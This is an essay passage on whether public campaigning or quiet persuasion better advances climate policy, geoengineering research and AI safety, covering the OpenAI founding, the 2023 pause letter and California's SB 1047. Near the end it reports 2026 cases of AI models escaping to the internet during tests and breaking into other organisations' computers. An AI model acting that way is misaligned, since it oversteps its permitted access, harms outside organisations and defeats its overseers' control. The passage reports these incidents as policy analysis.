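| Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) | Two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain | No sign of harm to the wider movement | No sign of harm to the cause |
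| Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* | German news articles and readers' comments | Short-lived gain in articles and left-leaning comments, loss in right-leaning comments | Not measured |
| Streyczek (2025), in *Disruptive Activism and Environmental Policy Support* | A German household survey around 29 Last Generation protests | No clear effect on support for the Green Party | No clear effect on concern |

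The French experiment is the largest and the hardest for supporters of disruption to dismiss, although it measured reactions immediately after people had read about a protest. Mayrhofer and colleagues followed reactions for longer, using a language model, checked against human readers, to rate the attitude to Fridays for Future in 2,376 articles and 225,121 comments. Attitudes to that group were changing anyway, so they compared what followed coverage of Last Generation with what followed coverage of Fridays for Future. The gain appeared within 30 days but not over longer periods. However, people who comment on news sites are not typical of the public, and friendlier comments do not show how people will vote.

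Streyczek estimated that a protest raised local support for the Greens by 1.3 points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 7, so the result does not prove that the blockades changed nothing. His more useful finding is that concern about the climate rose a day or two before the protests. Activists and the public may both have been reacting to the same news, in which case a researcher comparing surveys from before and after a protest could credit the protesters with a change that had already begun.

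These studies suggest that a moderate group gains when people encounter it alongside the radicals, can tell the two apart and already lean towards the cause. It is more likely to lose with a hostile audience, or when opponents persuade people that moderates and radicals are the same. British politicians tried to do this. For example, Grant Shapps, then the Conservative energy secretary, called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil".

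Just Stop Oil drew a lot of attention, but little of it explained what the group wanted. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience*, surveyed 250 people in July 2023. They found that 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people, or 7%, could describe its demand reasonably well. To count, an answer had to say that the group opposed new production of oil or other fossil fuels, not all use of them at once. Over three years, about 14% of the newspaper articles that mentioned the group also mentioned oil and gas licences.

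Even so, licences became a political issue. British newspapers ran 106 articles mentioning them in March 2023 and 1,304 that August, after a surge in coverage of Just Stop Oil. Public opinion moved against a ban on new licences that summer, mostly among Conservative voters, and had moved back by early 2025. Berglund and colleagues attribute the shift to the Conservative government's arguments about energy security. Labour had promised a ban and pursued it after winning the 2024 election. Just Stop Oil claimed victory and stopped its disruptive protests in 2025, but nobody can tell whether Labour would have pursued the ban without them. The protests' negative effects are easier to identify, since ministers cited the group when they gave the police new powers over protesters, and courts sent five of its activists to prison for four to five years.

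### Two American climate laws

The US Congress passed the Energy Act of 2020 inside a huge spending package, which Donald Trump signed that December. Hardly anyone noticed the law, and Bazelon and Yglesias counted it among the successes of their "Secret Congress". The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 followed years of climate campaigning. It passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50, with the vice-president breaking the tie, and no Republican in either chamber voted for it.

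| | Energy Act of 2020 | Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Both parties | Democrats only |
| Size | About $35 billion authorised, mostly over five years | About $369 billion over ten years in the first official estimate, with no ceiling on the main tax credits |
| Design | Research, and first large projects to prove new technology | Mainly tax credits for building, making or buying clean energy equipment |
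| Position at the end of 2025 | Congress had left it in place, but the administration had cancelled large awards for such projects | Congress had ended or shortened credits for wind, solar and electric cars, and kept those for nuclear power, batteries and carbon capture |

The Inflation Reduction Act, which drew more public attention than the Energy Act, was also far larger. Even if the cuts of 2025 had removed four-fifths of its original $369 billion, the remaining $74 billion would still be twice what the Energy Act had authorised. In the journal *Science* in 2023, John Bistline and colleagues compared results from nine groups of modellers, who expected the Inflation Reduction Act to bring emissions in 2030 to 33 to 40% below their 2005 level, compared with 25 to 31% without it. Research funding and tax credits do different things, though, and research that makes a technology cheap can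 reduce emissions in every country that buys it.

The quiet law has survived better in Congress than the Inflation Reduction Act. Democrats passed that act through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and Republicans used the same procedure to cut it back in July 2025. Both Senate votes were 51 to 50. The act's designers had expected it to gain defenders because most of the new factories were in Republican districts. About twenty House Republicans asked their leaders to spare some of the tax credits, but nearly all of them then voted for the cuts. The credits that survived were mostly for technologies Republicans already liked. This looks like the effect of party cues, although Republicans also needed money for tax cuts, and the wind and solar credits were expensive.

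The Energy Act passed quietly, but that did not protect its programmes from a hostile president. In May 2025 the Department of Energy cancelled $3.7 billion of awards for clean energy demonstration projects, the kind of work the act was meant to support. Much of the money for such projects had come from the 2021 infrastructure law, because the Energy Act mostly authorised spending without providing the money.

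It is also hard to say how public the Inflation Reduction Act was. Young activists from the Sunrise Movement had occupied a Democratic leader's office in 2018 to demand a "Green New Deal", and by 2020 every leading Democratic candidate for president had an ambitious climate plan. But the final text came from secret talks between the Democrats' Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, and Joe Manchin, a senator from coal-producing West Virginia. In a Washington Post and University of Maryland poll a year after the law passed, 71% of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about it. The campaign had made climate change a priority for Democrats without making the law famous, so the law had little public protection when Republicans set out to undo it.

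Two laws show very little about the effect of public attention. A bill worth hundreds of billions of dollars will draw more notice and more opposition than a research bill, whatever campaigners do. The party in power changed in 2025, and nobody knows how either law would have fared otherwise. Advocates of quiet work would need to show that Republicans would have accepted a law as large as the Inflation Reduction Act if climate campaigners had kept silent, and the failure of cap-and-trade makes that doubtful.

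Brilé Anderson, Tobias Böhmelt and Hugh Ward compared many European countries in *Public opinion and environmental policy output* (2017), using surveys and records of renewable energy policy from the 1970s to 2015. Governments adopted more renewable energy policies after the public began to give the environment higher priority. This agrees with Burstein's review of American research and suggests that public demand can matter where the parties are less divided. However, the number of policies doesn't measure their strength, and an oil crisis or a nuclear accident could change public opinion and policy at the same time.

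### Did research budgets follow attention?

Government spending on energy research has followed oil prices at least as closely as it has followed public concern about the climate. In rich countries it peaked around 1980, after two oil shocks and before most people had heard of global warming, and much of it went to nuclear power. It then fell for most of the next two decades, including the years after Hansen's testimony in 1988. American spending on renewable energy research recovered in the early 1990s, but from a very low level.

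In 2009, soon after news coverage of climate change peaked, Congress gave the first $400 million to ARPA-E, an agency that funds risky energy research. The publicity may have contributed to the funding, but oil had also reached a record price the previous summer, and Congress wanted to spend its way out of a recession. Congress had created the agency in 2007, in a law about American competitiveness that George W. Bush signed.

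ARPA-E's funding during Trump's first term suggests that research money can grow without much public attention to the budget. Trump proposed closing ARPA-E every year of that term. Congress refused each time and raised the agency's budget by 39%, from $306 million in 2017 to $425 million in 2020. Climate protests were growing in those years, so attention may have helped, but Republicans who would not vote for limits on emissions were willing to fund research on batteries and reactors. Senators from states with national laboratories had another reason to fund it.

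At the heavily publicized Paris climate summit in 2015, twenty governments promised to double their spending on clean energy research within five years. As a group, they fell well short. *Energy innovation funding and institutions in major economies* (2022), a study of eight large economies by Jonas Meckling and colleagues, linked the growth in spending partly to that pledge and partly to competition with China. Public attention therefore deserves some credit for the growth, but fear of falling behind China has little to do with how worried voters are about the climate.

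### When the public refuses an experiment

Clean energy research is popular, so publicity can help it or have no effect. Solar geoengineering is a harder test of whether public attention helps. It would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, for example by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere or sea salt into low clouds. It would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes warming, and it might change rainfall in ways that nobody can yet predict well.

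Researchers at Harvard planned an experiment called SCoPEx, in which a balloon about 20 km up would release up to two kilograms of particles, such as chalk, and measure how they spread and reacted. The first flight, planned for 2021 over northern Sweden, would have tested the equipment without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups objected. Harvard's advisory committee recommended a delay, the Swedish Space Corporation withdrew, and Harvard ended the project in 2024 without a flight.

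That April, scientists from the University of Washington began spraying sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California, to study how to make clouds brighter. City officials learned about it from the New York Times and ordered a halt. Consultants hired by the city found no significant danger to health or the environment, but in June the city council voted unanimously not to let the work resume. Documents later obtained by Politico's E&E News showed that the organisers had kept the test quiet partly to avoid alarming the public, and that they had hoped to follow it with a far larger test at sea.

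Supporters of these refusals have a good case. The main objection was to the technology that outdoor tests would help develop, rather than to any danger from two kilograms of chalk. That technology would affect everyone, and no institution exists through which most of the world's people could agree to it or reject it. Governments and oil companies might also use the prospect of artificial cooling to justify delaying emissions cuts. In 2022 a group of scholars called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering, partly because they saw no fair way to govern it. On this view, the Saami Council and the people of Alameda acted as citizens should, and the scientists should have asked first.

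The scientists argue that refusing to study a risk does not make it go away. If warming becomes severe, some government may try solar geoengineering regardless of Alameda's position, and knowing how the particles behave would then help. An experiment could also have revealed a problem and given opponents better arguments. In 2021, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine recommended a research programme of $100 million to $200 million over five years, with outdoor tests only where other methods could not supply the answer. Nobody can measure what the cancelled experiments would have taught. A single balloon flight might have taught little, but its cancellation also gave other researchers a reason not to try.

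Both sides should perhaps be more troubled by the state bans. Tennessee prohibited releasing substances into the air to change the temperature, weather or sunlight in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana passed bans in 2025. In Florida an offender can face five years in prison and a $100,000 fine. Much of the political support came from people who believe, without evidence, that the trails behind aircraft are chemicals the government is secretly spraying. Such laws can still stop scientific experiments, and they contain no procedure for a researcher to argue that an experiment should be allowed. Cambridge's residents had such a procedure in 1976, when a review board heard both sides on gene splicing and let the work continue under stricter rules.

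Public attention does not always stop this kind of research. In 2025 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including a few small outdoor experiments, and promised to consult local people first. The same year Stardust, a private company developing particles to reflect sunlight, raised $60 million from investors. A company that does not have to publish its plans is harder to stop than a university that publishes them, so refusing university experiments may leave more of the research to companies.

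## From quiet persuasion to public warnings about AI, 2014 to 2024

The scientists who sprayed sea salt in Alameda kept their test quiet partly to avoid alarming people. Researchers who worried about advanced AI had similar reasons for caution, and until 2023 most of them addressed other researchers, donors and company founders instead of voters.

### Why early researchers avoided publicity

Some feared that warnings would start a race, because it is hard to tell people that a machine might overpower humanity without also telling them how powerful it would be. In 2013 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who were connected with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described a simple model of such a race. Each team has some skill, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest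 c − s finishes first, and the chance that its AI causes a disaster is 1 − s.

Suppose two equally skilled teams both start with a safety level, s, of 0.9, so the chance of disaster is 10%. If one team drops to 0.8 to get ahead and the other responds by dropping to 0.7, the chance rises to 30%. Publicity might well attract more teams and reveal more about each team's progress, and in the model either change could increase the danger.

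Ridicule was another worry, and it was common. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The following year Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called Elon Musk's fears "hysterical", according to a journalist's message in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of correspondence made public through a lawsuit and by OpenAI. Musk, a billionaire, could ignore such ridicule more easily than a young scientist who needed a job in AI.

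Researchers also expected journalists to garble their ideas. In 2017 Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which belonged to the same small network of donors and researchers, argued that complicated ideas lose their detail in the mass media and keep more of it in books and long conversations. The main argument about AI risk is that a capable machine could do great harm while pursuing a harmless-sounding goal, and a reader who sees only a headline about robots turning evil misses it.

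The fear that AI risk would become a partisan issue came largely from what had happened with climate change. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, written after Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed reporters in early 2023, cites Guber's study of climate opinion and warns against letting the same partisan split develop over AI. Opinions about AI were then weak and did not follow party lines, so the paper recommends winning people over with honesty and respect before their views harden.

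These reasons were real, but they may flatter the early researchers a little. Holly Elmore, who in 2023 began organising protests for a pause in AI development, offered a simpler explanation. She said private persuasion was the only kind available because most officials and journalists had regarded the subject as science fiction, and that it also suited people who preferred technical work.

### One book, two kinds of result

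Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, is the best-known success of that quiet period. He argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could be impossible to control, and that teams racing to build one would skimp on precautions. The book is also the period's most uncomfortable success, because people in AI safety often say that it raised money for safety research but also helped bring about OpenAI, which went on to speed up the race.

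The evidence on money is fairly good. In August 2014 Musk recommended the book to his Twitter followers. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) announced the gift as funding for a global research programme. Most of it was for technical research, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre that Musk advised. In July 2015 some of this money and further funds from the foundation Open Philanthropy paid for a £1 million grant to Bostrom's institute and the Cambridge centre. *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (University of Oxford, 2015) stated that the institute's growth "follows" the book, which Musk and Bill Gates had endorsed.

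A press release from the author's own university is not an impartial source, and "follows" means only that the donation came after the book. Musk gave a different reason at the time. In Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he pointed to the leading AI researchers who had just signed an open letter calling for safety research. He had also attended the institute's conference that month. He was worried before the book appeared. In June 2014 he told a television interviewer that he had invested in AI companies to keep an eye on a potentially dangerous technology. The book probably strengthened his concern and made it easier for other donors and scientists to take seriously.

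For OpenAI, the clearest link is Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. In his blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and said Bostrom's book was the best thing he had seen on the topic. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided that almost certainly no one could. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

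Altman and Musk agreed on a plan in June 2015. Altman wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement", and he proposed holding back a public letter on regulation until the laboratory was under way. In November Musk told his colleagues to announce a $1 billion commitment, because a smaller sum would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI launched in December. Its founders argued publicly that many AI systems in many hands would be safer than a few, a claim that *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes and disputes. By February 2016 Musk was writing that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, was causing him "extreme mental stress".

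Altman had admired the book, shared its main fear and soon afterwards proposed a competitor to Google. The book probably influenced his proposal, but he mentioned Google in his email and not Bostrom, and a person can accept Bostrom's warning without concluding that he should build the machine himself. To reach that conclusion, Altman also had to believe that nobody could stop AI and that Google would be a bad owner of it.

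Musk later gave another explanation for OpenAI's founding. In April 2026, while suing Altman and OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission, he testified that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, a founder of Google, had called him a "speciesist" for preferring humans to AI. Fortune (2026) and Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* both reported the remark. Musk had a stake in the case and was recalling events from more than ten years earlier. The jury found for OpenAI that May (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but the verdict is little evidence of anyone's motives in 2015. The book could still have influenced Musk, since Page's remark would have mattered most to someone who already feared AI. Associated Press (2026) described protecting humanity from AI as the cause that had brought Musk and Altman together.

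OpenAI eventually received a little over $130 million as a nonprofit, far less than the promised billion but more than ten times Musk's gift for safety research. The two sums can't be compared directly, because OpenAI also employed safety researchers and DeepMind would have kept going without it. More importantly, although the book sold well, the readers who changed anything were a handful of rich or well-connected people, so this was hardly a case of mass attention. The example of OpenAI, which some cite as a warning against publicity, therefore shows a danger of the inside strategy, in which a few private decisions can have enormous effects and voters have no say.

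Some private persuasion failed. Musk testified that he had met President Obama in 2015 to explain his fears, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), but no AI law followed. In other cases, the effect took years. The British investor Ian Hogarth read *Superintelligence* and wrote up his thoughts for friends. In *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom*, he wrote that he was most struck by the argument that the winner of an arms race was unlikely to be careful. In 2023 the British government put him in charge of its new AI taskforce.

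### Three warnings in ten weeks

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, in an open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Brookings quotes one of the letter's questions: "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" More than 30,000 people eventually signed. No major laboratory announced a pause, and Musk, one of the signatories, had registered a new AI company two weeks before the letter was published.

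Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the danger for about twenty years, thought the letter's demands were too modest. On 29 March he argued in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that broke the rules. When a reporter raised his article at a White House briefing the next day, people in the room laughed. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. They would have found it hard to endorse the letter or Yudkowsky's article, but the statement didn't require them to do anything.

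Governments did a great deal about AI that year, but the dates support crediting the warnings for only part of it.

| Date | Event | Had the decision come before the first letter? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | The US National Science Foundation offers $20 million for safety research, partly from Open Philanthropy | Yes |
| 13 March | Britain announces a taskforce on large AI models | Yes |
| 22 March | Open letter on a six-month pause | |
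| 29 March | Yudkowsky's TIME article | |
| 24 April | Britain gives the taskforce £100 million | The taskforce, yes; the sum was new |
| 30 May | One-sentence statement on extinction | |
| 7 June | Britain announces an AI safety summit | No |
| 18 June | Hogarth becomes head of the taskforce, with a focus on safety | No |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary safety promises at the White House | No |
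| 25 October | Leading AI companies and philanthropists announce a safety research fund of over $10 million | No |
| 30 October | President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI | No, though it built on federal guidance from 2022 and January 2023 |
| 1–2 November | Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union sign a declaration | No |

The British taskforce is the most informative case. The government announced it nine days before the open letter, and in April ministers still spoke largely of building British AI and using it in public services. By the summer, the taskforce's main job was to study the dangers of AI. Publicity may have changed what the money was for, but nothing in the table suggests that it led the government to create the taskforce.

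Even that change has other possible causes. GPT-4 impressed politicians directly. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's most respected scientists, left Google in early May to speak about the risks. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street on 24 May, six days before the extinction statement. *Big bang, low bar* notes that officials there and in the White House were discussing existential risk before the summit. Biden's deputy chief of staff said the president also found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

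The public warnings and the private meetings probably helped each other. Ministers could take a strange idea more seriously once famous scientists had endorsed it, and someone like Hogarth was available to turn the ministers' interest into a programme. The request for a pause failed, but the subject was on the agenda within weeks. The value of that attention depends on what lasted. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the British taskforce became a permanent institute and outlived the government that founded it, much as Downs would have predicted.

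### Should campaigners ask the public for a pause?

In the summer and autumn of 2023, Elmore argued for going further. She thought AI safety had used only half of the available methods. Like Trippenbach's group two years later, she argued that public demand would help safety groups get laws with fewer concessions to industry. She argued it would also strengthen insiders such as the Alignment Research Center, which tested AI models for dangerous abilities but depended on companies for access. If the public were angry enough, she argued, companies might beg for such tests in order to look responsible.

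She also defended the simplicity of "Pause AI", by which she meant an indefinite worldwide halt to developing the most advanced models until it was safe to continue. She argued that campaigners only needed to communicate a direction, since legislatures would draft the law. A call for a pause was hard to misunderstand in a dangerous way, whereas "regulate AI" could mean almost anything. A pause would also make companies prove their products safe instead of making critics prove them dangerous. She considered delay, a common complaint about regulation, a benefit, and pointed out that a US federal agency takes 3.4 years on average to complete a full environmental review.

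Her evidence that the public was ready came from polls. After the open letter, between 58% and 61% of Americans told YouGov that they supported a pause, depending on the wording, though a repeat by the research group Rethink Priorities found 51%. These polls measured agreement with a pause, not how much the issue would matter to voters at an election. Her historical examples, including the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the prohibition of alcohol, are a biased sample because campaigns that fail are less likely to become famous. Prohibition also lasted only thirteen years, which makes it a weak precedent for a policy that has to stay in force until the danger has passed.

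Elmore thought the largest danger was politicisation. She imagined Trump saying he wanted to pause AI and his opponents rejecting the idea overnight. She saw little that campaigners could do to prevent this beyond building a coalition too varied to be identified with either party, and she expected AI to become political whether or not they got involved. Trump has since championed data centres, which is also a party cue, but in the opposite direction. She also acknowledged a technical danger. If a pause limited computing power while methods kept improving, the first large training run afterwards could produce a sudden jump in ability.

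Others who feared AI just as much thought the publicity had already come too soon. One of them warned in June 2023 that the year's success could backfire if dangerous AI was still more than ten years away. In that case, by 2028 people would have seen useful products and some ordinary harms, but nothing close to extinction. Politicians who had staked their reputations on the warnings would look silly, and it would be harder to persuade anyone just as the danger approached. The same person advised saying openly that nobody knew the timing, and staying on good terms with researchers who worked on present harms, since those researchers might soon appear to have been right.

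One reply at the time was that AI would keep improving visibly, so few people would think the warnings had been false alarms. The evidence so far favours that reply. Most Americans in the Associated Press-NORC poll of autumn 2026 thought AI was developing too fast, which is not what people would say if they felt misled about its importance. But the prediction it answered was about 2028 and later, and part of that prediction does not depend on timing. If safeguards prevent harm for years, the people who demanded them may look foolish.

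Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had a different doubt. He had come to think that a pause would be better than no pause, but he was not convinced that campaigning for one would make the world better. He discussed this with Elmore in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, which a writer who posts as jacobjacob arranged after the two had attended a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office in September 2023. Miles's sign at the protest read "Careful Now", because he couldn't think of anything else short enough that he fully believed.

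His reason was that politics gives little feedback. An engineer can take a problem apart and test the pieces, but a campaigner may never learn whether a protest helped, and political actions often backfire. He also worried that adding general complaints about technology to the argument about uncontrollable AI would give opponents a weak point to attack, because he thought most new technology had turned out well. Elmore answered that the public does not need the full argument, and that most people would accept a delay in exchange for more safety. She said one of her fellow organisers was unsure whether a pause was good policy but more confident that campaigning for it was good.

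That last position is coherent, though it sounds odd. A campaign for a pause may lead to something milder, such as compulsory testing, but the campaigners also risk getting the pause they asked for. Miles's uncertainty is harder to answer, though it applies to quiet work too. In the same conversation, he doubted that explaining the danger to AI companies was clearly a good idea, because it also tells them how powerful the technology could be. The early researchers had the same worry. Someone in 2014 could not have known whether giving Altman a copy of *Superintelligence* would make the world safer. Anyone who avoids public campaigning because of this uncertainty would, by the same reasoning, have to avoid private briefings too.

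### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The publicity of 2023 also angered people who studied what AI was already doing, such as misidentifying faces, copying artists' work or helping governments watch their citizens. In an editorial, *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema, made the argument most fully. They wrote that governments pass only so many laws a year, and that funders and researchers also have limits, so making an improbable extinction a global priority leaves less for workers' rights, privacy and cybersecurity.

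They added that the two kinds of danger can call for opposite rules. Banning companies from releasing their models openly might help stop an AI from escaping control, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. This is their best point, because it would hold even if time and money were unlimited. They also conceded that talk of a rogue AI had made policymakers notice AI safety in general.

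That concession exposes a gap in the argument. Attention is limited, but attention to extinction might come at the expense of football or tax policy rather than AI's present harms. It might also bring reporters to AI who then write about facial recognition. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, separates the steps the claim needs. Talk of extinction would have to increase excitement about AI and investment in it, and these would then have to draw effort away from present harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation for the first step, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then led to the fear.

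Erich Grunewald, who worked on AI governance and said he was closer to the camp worried about extinction, looked in late 2023 for signs that this worry was distracting from AI's other harms. Biden's order dealt at length with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. Members of Congress from both parties had introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. The Bletchley summit, by contrast, was a possible sign of distraction, since three of its four discussions of risks concerned catastrophe, though the organisers had said that existing bodies were better placed to handle other risks.

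Critics of AI's present harms also continued to receive funding. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, or about $110,000 a year. In November 2023 ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. However, foundations plan grants months ahead, so some of these decisions may have predated the spring's headlines.

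Grunewald also compared Google searches from January 2022 onwards. After allowing for general interest in AI, he estimated that a typical rise (one standard deviation) in searches about existential risk went with a moderate fall (0.3 standard deviations) in searches about copyright and a rise of the same size in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other effects were close to zero. The calculation assumes that no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search at once, which he admitted was unrealistic. He later decided that the question was not very important, because people who think extinction is a fantasy will regard any time spent on it as wasted, whatever the search figures show. He thought they would do better to argue about the risk itself.

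Experiments avoid the problem of unmeasured events. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across groups. Everyone then rated various dangers.

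Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points. In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

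One result did favour the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Testing many hypotheses makes some appear true by chance, and after a correction for this, the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found no such effect, but it included no Britons, so it cannot rule out an effect in Britain.

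The experiments are good evidence that a few frightening headlines do not make people stop caring about biased software. They are weaker evidence about the effects of months of coverage. People filling in rating scales can also rate every danger highly, whereas a minister with one free slot in the legislative timetable has to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes a similar distinction, saying that the findings count against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Richards and colleagues were mainly worried about institutions, so Hoes and Gilardi have answered only part of their argument.

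### California's test

In 2024 the California legislature considered both kinds of danger. In February Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to prevent AI catastrophes. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement the year before.

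Google, Meta, OpenAI and many investors opposed the bill, as did some academics and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Musk, Hinton and a large group of Hollywood actors supported it. After Wiener softened the bill, Anthropic said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The Senate passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May, and the Assembly passed the final one by 48 to 16 in August. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

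Supporters said Newsom had defied the public. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that support among Californians rose from 59% in July to 70% in late August. But in a poll commissioned by the California Chamber of Commerce, respondents heard about a new state agency, heavy fines for small companies and businesses that might leave, and only 28% were in favour, with 46% against. Opinions that swing by 42 points with the wording are not yet firm, and a governor can safely ignore them, especially one who, like Newsom, could not stand for a third term.

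Culpepper's theory of quiet politics explains some of this, since few voters were following the bill, but it explains less well why the companies that opposed the bill lost so heavily in the legislature. Newsom may also have meant what he wrote in his veto message. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a company used its model somewhere risky. Some people who wanted regulation agreed with him.

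In the weeks around the veto, Newsom signed 17 other AI bills, many of them about deepfakes and other present harms. If talk of extinction had been crowding out such measures, the effect should have been visible in California in 2024. Instead, Newsom signed measures against present harms and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risks. As with spray cans, the cheaper and more familiar remedies were adopted.

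A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same senator. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but leaves out the duty to take reasonable care. The fight over SB 1047 probably helped, because it led Newsom to ask experts what kind of law he should accept, and Wiener drew on their answer.

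## The dispute over a popular AI safety movement, 2025 to 2026

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in 2024 convinced some people in AI safety that moderate proposals and private meetings could not beat the companies' lobbying. By the summer of 2025, protest groups such as PauseAI were gaining support within the field, and a well-known training programme for safety researchers had begun to steer recruits towards movement-building. Leicht wrote his September essay to stop this shift. He believed that most people already wanted some regulation of AI, and that organisers were more likely to waste this support than to strengthen it.

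### Why Leicht expected a movement to fail

Leicht argued that nobody yet knows which AI policies will prove useful, because the answer changes with the technology. It depends, for instance, on how good Chinese models are, and on whether companies gain new abilities by training larger models or by letting finished ones compute for longer. But members of a mass movement judge its success by the demands they joined to support, so a new demand can feel like betrayal and set off infighting. Leicht compared this to the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different grievances behind one policy, but whose supporters did not then move together to another cause. He also thought the requests safety groups were making in 2025, such as company transparency and protection for whistleblowers, were too small to rally anyone.

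One large demand, a ban on superintelligence, has since stayed fairly constant. Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agreed that such AI was safe and the public strongly supported building it. The signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill with a similar ban.

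Unlike a limit on computing power, a ban on a level of ability does not go out of date when training methods change. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill covers any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. But a regulator would have to judge whether a system met that definition before a company finished building it, and no agreed test exists.

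A movement also needs to see whether it is winning. Road safety campaigners can measure their progress by the fall in deaths, even as they move from seat belts to car design and then to speed limits. Leicht could think of no such measure for extinction risk. Some apparent victories might even do harm. If a company stopped releasing its best models and used them only internally, campaigners might celebrate, but outsiders would know less about what the models could do.

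MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) lists cases from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached the internet during tests and broke into other organisations' computers. Campaigners can count such escapes as a partial measure of the risk, much as they count road deaths, but the count would be less reliable because most of the information comes from the companies. A fall could mean that the companies control their models better or that they disclose fewer escapes.

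Leicht's third worry was that other causes would take over the movement. Most people who want AI regulation are not mainly afraid of losing control of AI, so organisers would have to recruit them through fears about jobs, the environment or big technology companies. Those subjects are easier to campaign on, so the movement would drift towards them. Politicians could then satisfy the demand for "AI regulation" with a law that did nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

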